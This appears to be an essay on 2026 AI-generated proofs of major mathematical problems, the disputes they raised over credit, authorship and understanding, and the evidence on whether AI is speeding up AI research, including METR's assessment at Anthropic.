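On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof of C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and forms a vortex. The vortex spirals inward and stretches out, spinning ever faster while its energy stays finite. One can write down almost any flow and use the equation to calculate the force it would need, but a flow whose speed becomes infinite normally needs a force that is not smooth. In OpenAI's solution, the terms for acceleration, pressure and friction become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

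OpenAI's staff began work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They assigned groups of AI agents to every Millennium problem still open. Some groups tried to prove that fluids stay smooth, while others tried to make one break down. Nearly 100 agents worked on the simpler Euler equations, which leave out friction. After about 50 hours, the agents found a blowup that needed no outside force.

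This persuaded the staff to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. They moved agents from the other problems, gave them the Euler result, and used the company's coding tool, Codex, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing had cost several million dollars.

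### Where the method came from

Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had laid the groundwork. They built a flow in layers, each a finer ripple on the one before. Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, explained on Mastodon that the existing flow amplifies each new ripple until it dominates, just in time for the next to be added. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used infinitely many layers to prove blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but the outside forces on the layers added up to a rough force, which they still had to find a way to make smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

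Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had been working on this remaining step with the help of several companies' models. They obtained a blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations on 15 August and verified it in Lean a week later. They planned to rewrite the proof so that people could read it, but word got out, and they published about 12 hours before OpenAI did.

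Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had benefited from their work. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that he called it a "bright red flag" that OpenAI's proof used a smooth force, because he knew of almost nobody else using one. He had also put drafts into Codex throughout the project, and says OpenAI did not answer when he asked whether its model had been trained on them. But he added that he had not seen the proof and was not accusing anyone.

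OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public, and that the proofs differ significantly. It conceded that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. OpenAI had been training the new model since 28 August, about two weeks after the pair's breakthrough, so the dates do not rule out the possibility that such data influenced it.

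The smooth force is weak evidence of copying, because statements C and D both require one and OpenAI had assigned agents to all four statements. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. The rumour itself was useful because it suggested that spending millions of dollars on such a problem might be worthwhile. Only OpenAI's training records could show whether the drafts also helped, and Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation.

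Even if the drafts did help, the agents went beyond them. Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved Navier–Stokes. They had an unverified proof for an easier version, and their published Euler result, unlike OpenAI's, needed an outside force. The drafts were also partly AI work. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read.

The prediction that a machine cannot go beyond the human record failed, though both teams started from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's ideas. In June, Howlett (2026) reported in *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* that new results challenged AI's promise on these equations and suggested "a more human path forward". Three months later, AI systems had used the human approach to complete the work.

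The dispute also supports Jaron Lanier's complaint that translators unknowingly supply material for the programs that compete with them. A mathematician may have helped train the system that overtook him, and the company that built it could not say for certain whether he had.

### A sum with no shortcut

The November result, VP ≠ VNP, is about how much arithmetic a calculation needs. The *permanent* of a square table of numbers is the sum of all the products that can be made by multiplying one number from each row without using any column twice. The *determinant* uses the same products but subtracts half of them, chosen by a fixed rule. If the rows of the table are 1, 2 and 3, 4, the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 and the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2.

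A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 billion billion of these products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. The permanent can be used, for example, to count the ways to give 20 workers one job each when each worker can do only some of the jobs.

In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is no such shortcut. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the conjecture in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Roughly, a formula is in the class VP if the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size *n*, such as n³ or n¹⁰. The class VNP contains the permanent, and if the permanent were in VP, the rest of VNP would be too. Proving that VP ≠ VNP therefore means proving that no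 fixed power of *n* is enough for the permanent.

Anthropic published a proof on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI published another less than four hours later. Anthropic's shows that the number of steps needed to calculate the permanent of a table with n rows must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3). Any fixed power n^c equals 2^(c log n), so the new bound eventually overtakes it, though n may have to be very large. If the constant were 1, the bound would pass n³ only for tables with more than 134 million rows. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the permanent may be far harder to calculate than either paper proves.

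People had tried for decades to prove something like this. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), nobody had improved on a bound of about n² log n for the permanent in more than 40 years. One large research programme aimed to solve the problem with algebraic geometry, but neither proof relies on it. Both end with diagonalization, a nineteenth-century technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher quoted in 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026), said the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

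Anthropic says that an internal version of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of Lean, while its researchers helped with the presentation. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company posted the proof before any human mathematician had checked it. The ELIZA effect therefore cannot explain the result, because the proof passed the Lean check before readers could be impressed by it. Aaronson considers this kind of checking considerably stricter than what journals normally require.

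The view that AI's ability is borrowed from people fits the evidence somewhat better. Aaronson's first impression was that the two companies' arguments were similar, as one would expect if both models had learned from the same papers. Fortnow also found familiar tools in Anthropic's proof. But experts who knew the same papers and tools had not found the proof in 47 years.

### The work people did

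People contributed to these results by writing the earlier mathematics, choosing the problems, running the systems, and judging what the answers were worth.

The earlier mathematics was essential, but the companies have not always acknowledged it. Vidmar (2026), in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000*, reports that two mathematicians recognised their own arguments, uncited, in proofs that OpenAI released in August. Lean had approved every step, but it checks whether an argument is valid, not whether its source is credited.

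People had also posed all the problems. Valiant's conjecture was famous as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the claim that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Two rival companies probably worked on it at the same time because it was famous. Finding a question whose answer is worth knowing can take a mathematician years, and none of these results shows that a machine can do it.

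Choosing problems also affects how the results look to outsiders. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow thought this might be more progress in theoretical computer science than in the previous three decades, but noted that the AI had solved under 10 per cent of the problems it was given. That implies it was given more than 3,700 problems. Likewise, OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems in September and announced a solution to one. People who hear only about the successes will overestimate a machine's chance of solving the next problem.

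The contribution of the people running the systems varied most. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's staff decided which problems to drop, which results to share and when to switch to a better model. This resembles a research director's work, and it may well have determined whether the attempt succeeded. But pointing a student towards a promising problem is not the same as proving the theorem, and by OpenAI's account nobody on its staff supplied the missing argument. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song reported doing much less for a long-sought algorithm they published on the same day as the VP ≠ VNP proofs. They wrote that the main ideas came entirely from AI, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they had checked the argument and made it clearer.

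### Solving a problem and understanding it

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration against the way AI companies were using their subject. Tao (2026) posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

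The medallists explain that anyone who solved a famous problem used to have almost certainly found new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify until they could teach them to students. A company that uses the problem as a benchmark can stop once it has the answer. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false statements ever faster could "destroy fertile ground", and that ideas from AI will never fully develop unless people are willing to work on them.

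Tao (2026) had applied this argument to Navier–Stokes five days before OpenAI's announcement. He wrote that engineers already know from experience what their fluid simulations can and cannot do, so a blowup would not change weather forecasting. In his view, the problem was valuable mainly for the mathematics that people would invent while trying to solve it, and a solution generated mostly by AI might spoil it for that purpose.

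There is already evidence that a proof can arrive without understanding. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, described it in messages that Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, published. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and its central construction "some alien craziness". In November, Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics, and released only the Lean code. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. (Alpöge had first said 250,000, as a joke.)

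Moshkovitz's reaction counts against the idea that models only rearrange what people have written. She knew the human approaches to the conjecture as well as almost anyone, and this construction was not one of them. Her exchange with OpenAI's model Astra also suggests that machines can help with understanding. When she asked it what one part of the proof achieved, it assembled a reasonable answer from claims scattered through the paper.

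Other AI-assisted results have been easier to follow. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three November results by how well people had "digested" them. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu's readable proof that the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force came first. Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof of the same for Navier–Stokes came second. It follows a strategy experts had expected, using a computer to find an approximate solution and then proving that an exact one exists nearby, but the paper still needed work. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came last. All three relied heavily on AI, so the ranking seems to depend largely on how much work people had put into explaining them.

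More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, but Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed with it. He replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, runs to thousands of pages by many people, more than any one mathematician can fully understand. Nguyen is right that mathematicians have accepted such proofs, but people wrote that one over decades, and the people writing each part understood it at the time. Mathematicians may come to understand each part of the AI proofs too, if enough of them want to spend their time on it.

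What mathematicians do next should show whether the medallists' fears come true. If textbooks in ten years teach methods that first appeared in these proofs, the problems will have served their old purpose of giving mathematicians new methods.

### Who signs the proof

Mathematicians and companies also disagree about whose name belongs on such a paper. According to *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026), the Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for people. OpenAI signs its papers as a company. Anthropic lists its model as the author, and the byline of its VP ≠ VNP paper is "Claude · Anthropic". Park Han-woo, a dean at Yeungnam University in South Korea, interprets the Leiden Declaration as a warning that AI's answers must not replace scholars' judgement and responsibility.

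Readers can usually tell from the author's name on a paper who had the ideas, who will answer for mistakes, and who deserves the reward. With AI-generated proofs, these may be different parties. Claude may have had the ideas, but it cannot answer for mistakes, such as failing to cite a mathematician, and it does not need rewards such as a job. Naming the model also advertises a product. A company can answer for a paper, but its name does not show which employees did what, or whether any of them understood the proof.

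Khanna, Putterman and Song found a sensible compromise. They signed their paper, took responsibility for checking it, and stated that the main ideas came from AI. This satisfies the demand for human authors without requiring anyone to claim ideas they did not have. The same approach would be harder to apply to Anthropic's paper, because nobody had checked the proof, and a person who signs for a proof ought to have checked it.

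### What remains of the critiques

The mathematical results refute the claim that a machine's ability exists only in its audience's perception, at least for this kind of work. Claude's proof about the permanent is valid whether or not Claude *understands* the permanent, and one may still deny that it does. Cosma Shalizi's statement that language models do not reason is also hard to maintain, unless "reasoning" means something that isn't needed to prove theorems that experts had failed to prove for decades.

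The results also count against the claim that machines cannot get far beyond the people they learned from. Shalizi and Henry Farrell made a more careful prediction, that models will do worse on unfamiliar problems than on common ones. A success rate below 10 per cent on open problems is compatible with that prediction, though a system with that rate can still solve problems that people could not.

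These results strengthen Lanier's argument about credit and pay. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa spent years developing a method, and companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars used AI to make headlines in the same field within days.

Harry Collins's objection that AlphaZero succeeded only where exhaustive rules settle the result also still holds. Lean supplies such rules for mathematics, so agents can try thousands of ideas and have the bad ones reliably rejected. No similar program can check whether a government's housing policy is sound. These proofs are therefore strong evidence about AI's ability to do checkable work, but much weaker evidence about the rest of what superintelligence would have to do.

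Critics can also retreat to the claim that AI will not invent the really new ideas. Fortnow makes a version of this claim in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), where he writes that settling P versus NP will take new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He also recalls that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from even filling in the details of his proofs, and admits he failed to imagine that it would be finding the proofs itself within five years.

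## Do human institutions limit how fast AI can improve itself?

Engineers can train a new AI model and test whether it beats the old one, so some of their work can be checked much as a proof can. AI systems that can prove theorems might therefore take over a good part of AI research. Both I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and the amplification premise depend on this. Several critics accept that AI can help build AI but expect progress to stay gradual, because research also depends on experiments, organisations and knowledge built up over centuries.

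### Chollet's argument

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google and known for the deep learning software Keras, published "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" in November 2017. Chollet attributed the idea of an intelligence explosion to a "profound misunderstanding" of intelligence and of how self-improving systems behave. The argument starts with two claims about people, then turns to the history of science. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes the two claims from Chollet's own summary.

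Chollet first argues that intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain suits a human body and a life among other people, and a newborn's brain put into an octopus on the sea floor might not survive a week. He concludes that general intelligence does not exist, and that our surroundings currently limit us more than our brains do. For example, most people with extremely high IQs do nothing extraordinary.

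This objection is reasonable against a machine that could do anything anywhere, but the amplification premise requires only a machine that is good at AI research. An AI laboratory is also a situation to which engineers can fit a model, and they have been doing so.

Chollet argues that most of what a person can do is stored outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. Someone born 10,000 years ago had much the same brain as a modern physicist but could not have done any physics. On this view, no single brain has ever designed anything more intelligent than itself, and no single AI will either. Chollet holds that civilisation, including its machines, slowly improves itself.

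Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet mocks the idea that intelligence gives its owner almost supernatural power over the environment. Yudkowsky replies that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view, and that the civilisation of 2017 would have looked like magic in 1517. The chimpanzee is the better example, because people in 1517 had the same brains as people in 2017. The later advances came from accumulated knowledge, as Chollet says. But chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn algebra, which suggests that the brain also matters a great deal.

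Chollet's picture of one machine working alone is also out of date. The agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem were more like a small scientific community than a single brain.

The last step of Chollet's argument, a comparison with science, is the strongest. Science improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries. The number of scientists has also grown exponentially. Yet Chollet thinks that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. Each field gets harder as people make the easy discoveries, students need longer to reach the frontier, and bigger fields are harder to coordinate. He expects AI to follow the same pattern, so that intelligence grows linearly, as Mind Matters (2018) put it, and never explodes.

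Whether progress looks linear depends on how it is measured. Nobody has a unit for advances in physics, but progress in computer chips can be measured by their density. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This supports Chollet's claim that ideas get harder to find, but the progress those researchers sustained was still exponential.

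Chollet has since become more open to general machine intelligence. In 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, and published a set of puzzles, ARC, to test it. In 2024, according to the podcast page for Mindscape's *François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence*, he thought language models would never be truly intelligent but other approaches might get there. That December an OpenAI model called o3 did far better on ARC than earlier models had, and Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough, though not AGI. Weeks later he announced a company, Ndea, to build AGI himself. These developments are consistent with the argument about science, because someone can expect AGI and still expect it to make steady progress.

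### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on institutions. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electricity, which took decades to raise productivity because owners had to redesign their factories around it. In slides published in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method, such as a language model, from building products with it and from the spread of those products. People then have to adapt their work, and a better model speeds up only the first of these stages.

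AI spreads most slowly in uses where its mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor studied about 50 programs that predict what individuals will do, for purposes such as setting insurance premiums or assessing criminals. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. A more ambitious product, Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly.

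Experiments take time too. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better driving allowed more driving, which produced better data. This took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that new knowledge about medicine or economic policy will require experiments on people, and that societies will limit how many of these experiments companies can run.

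Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who wrote *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They think the boldest users set the pace, not the most cautious ones. Hospitals may avoid AI for predicting sepsis, but they cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. (Asking a chatbot to look over a treatment plan is a much smaller step than letting it choose the treatment, so this says little about how soon doctors will hand over decisions.)

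They point out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the skill does not have to take two decades to learn. Cars needed so much practice because their software learned inefficiently. A teenager has already spent 16 years seeing and moving before the first lesson, but the example still shows that far less road data can be enough. This applies less to medicine, where, as Kevin Kelly pointed out about research on ageing, even a very clever researcher has to wait for results.

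The two sides are closer on self-improvement than on anything else. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because it is mainly about AI's effects on society. Still, they suspect that AI research may stall. The number of papers has been doubling in under two years, but the field has kept to one design, the transformer, for most of a decade, and a study of other sciences found that new ideas have more trouble catching on in crowded fields. They expect automation to increase gradually, with no single moment at which machines take over. Alexander and colleagues also expect gradual change, but argue that change without a sudden jump can still be very fast, and compare it to the steep, continuous face of Mount Everest.

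So the institutions in the essay mostly slow the use of AI outside the companies that build it. An AI company needs no regulator's permission to use its newest model to write training code, and its staff are unusually good at using such models. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that hospitals will adopt AI slowly, even if Alexander and colleagues are right that AI laboratories will progress quickly. The best systems would then, for a time, be far ahead of anything that most people used.

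### Newport's "rhetorical crutch"

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, thinks the idea that AI will improve itself is a way of avoiding technical questions. Newport (2026) writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether anyone can, and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. The companies avoid this problem by claiming that their models will solve it. Newport calls that a "rhetorical crutch", used since Good's day to discuss science fiction solemnly without dealing with the relevant details.

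Newport is right that the self-improvement claim can be used to explain away anything machines can't yet do. If someone asks how a machine will learn to plan a ten-year project, saying "a better machine will find out" doesn't answer the question. But Newport is no more detailed when he says the companies are many innovations away from superintelligence, because he doesn't name any of those innovations. People can also measure part of the self-improvement claim, namely how much today's models speed up the work of building the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which seems to be what Newport has in mind, calls full self-improvement "not inevitable" and offers company data on that narrower question.

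### When growth speeds up, holds steady or fades

Chollet and Good describe the same feedback loop and disagree about its strength. Suppose that each time AI doubles in ability, research goes *a* times as fast. Suppose also that the next doubling takes *b* times as much research, because the easier ideas have gone. The next doubling then takes *b*/*a* times as long as the last one. If the first doubling takes a year, the possibilities look like this:

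| Which effect is stronger | Months for each doubling | Ability after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI's help (*b*/*a* = ½) | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 ... | Infinite after two years, on paper |
| Neither (*b*/*a* = 1) | 12, 12, 12, 12 ... | 1,024 times the start |
| Rising difficulty (*b*/*a* = 2) | 12, 24, 48, 96 ... | 11 times the start |

In the last row, ability grows by the same amount every year, which is Chollet's linear progress. Economists often write the model as dA/dt = cA^p, where A is ability and c sets the starting speed. If p is above 1, ability reaches infinity in a finite time. If p equals 1, growth is exponential, and if p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time. The last row is the case where p is 0.

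Ability can't become infinite in reality, because an intelligence explosion would end when it ran out of electricity, chips or useful ideas. But the first five doublings in the top row take less than two years and multiply ability by 32, so a feedback loop could change a lot before it reached one of those limits.

The chip figures give a rough idea of *b*/*a* for one industry. An 18-fold increase in researchers over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before. That rise is not steep, but chip designers had to keep hiring even though they used ever faster computers throughout, so the help they got from their own products did not keep up with the rising difficulty. Computers did only some of the work, and the dispute over AI is largely about how much of the work it can do.

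The part of the work that AI does not speed up can limit the overall gain. Imagine a project with eight weeks of programming followed by two weeks of waiting for a training run. If AI makes the programming instantaneous, the project becomes five times as fast, taking two weeks instead of ten, but further improvements in programming will not shorten it. Researchers might get around this limit by designing smaller experiments or choosing them better. Otherwise, the pace depends on a company's supply of chips, and chip factories take years to build.

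### What METR found at Anthropic

The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

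The published evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The comparison also assumes that a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress at every level of the index.

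METR guessed that AI's help accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it had no decisive evidence about AI's share. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about that share. AI was not yet making major contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

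Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress requires a much larger speedup in researchers' work. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how well its developers use that power. If computing power grows no faster than before, developers' methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, or 2 to 3 times allowing for uncertainty. Improving those methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that 2 to 3 times, or 4 to 9 times. Several months of fast progress have also used up some of the easier ideas, which raises Cotra's estimate to about 10 times.

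In informal polls, some Anthropic staff put their own speed-up as high as 12 times. The polls' agreement with Cotra's estimate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimate depends on how much experiments matter relative to researchers' work. If experiments mattered twice as much, Cotra's method would use the cube instead of the square, giving 8 to 27 times before any allowance for harder ideas. METR gave the polls little weight. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in a risk report, and its earlier experiment with programmers had shown that people can be very wrong about whether AI is making them faster.

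Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic had cut the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR on the point that Chollet and Good disagree about. Newport complained that the companies avoid technical details, and in this case Anthropic has the details but is withholding them.

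Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the speed of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for doubled progress. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it.

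### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents finished the research tasks that staff gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46 per cent of the time in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Results varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

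An agent's success rate can be used to estimate how much it speeds up research. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, assigning it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes, and the researcher must do the whole task if the agent fails. With a 46 per cent success rate, the researcher's average time falls from 180 minutes to about 117, so such tasks go about 1.5 times as fast. March's rate gives only 1.1, while a rate of 79 per cent gives 3.1. Further gains in reliability would therefore increase the speed-up more than earlier ones did, at least until checking took up most of the remaining time.

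Staff also choose which tasks to give agents. The figures understate the improvement if staff handed over harder work as the year went on, and overstate it if they learned to avoid jobs that agents fail at. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) warned that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures because research has many possible bottlenecks. People at the company still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to train larger models.

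Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in how fast its models improve. In October, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that DeepMind's internal index of model ability had kept rising at the same rate. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment.

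By late November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and quicker releases. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is far less than Good's machine would do. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. Kavukcuoglu may have seen newer data, but an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than the index. The two are compatible if AI was already helping in October without yet raising the overall rate.

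Both companies could be right about their different results, since Anthropic may have got more out of AI than its rivals. But if DeepMind's engineers have capable models and its progress has not sped up, having AI write the code is evidently not enough to make progress faster.

### Telling a lasting speed-up from a temporary one

Even if AI doubles the pace of progress, the speedup may not last. Suppose AI makes researchers ten times as productive and then stops improving as a researcher. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, the boost yields about 3.3 extra doublings, since 2 to the power 3.3 is about 10. Progress then returns to its old pace. Progress stays twice as fast only if AI's contribution keeps growing, and an intelligence explosion requires that contribution to grow faster than the difficulty of the work.

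Some gains can happen only once. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, forecast that that period's faster progress would fade once reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, took up a large share of computing power. A company that raises this share from 1 per cent to 50 multiplies it by 50, but can then at most double it. Anthropic's acceleration began in late 2025. METR thinks causes other than AI's help played a larger part at that time, so one-off gains of this kind may explain some of the acceleration.

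Combined figures can also suggest an acceleration when no single company's growth is speeding up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold annually and Anthropic about tenfold, but the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew faster each year because Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Measures that pool companies' models could give the same false impression if a fast-improving developer supplied more of the models each year.

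The type of task also matters. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. It found no speedup on a fourth measure, which gave models no access to outside tools, but there were too few data to rule one out. METR's estimate also covers well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the finding applies to messier work. One of the messiest tasks is deciding which research direction deserves a year of a company's computing power. If models improve quickly at everything except such decisions, the speed of AI improvement will still depend on people.

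A company could test the feedback loop directly. It could randomly assign research projects to teams using either its newest model or the previous one, give every team the same computing power, and compare how much each team improved a model in three months. The company could estimate *a* by repeating this with every new model, and *b* from its records of how much research each past advance took. If the newest model's advantage kept growing faster than the difficulty of the work, Chollet's comparison with science would no longer hold for AI research. If the advantage shrank with each generation, the doubled pace of 2026 would probably be temporary.
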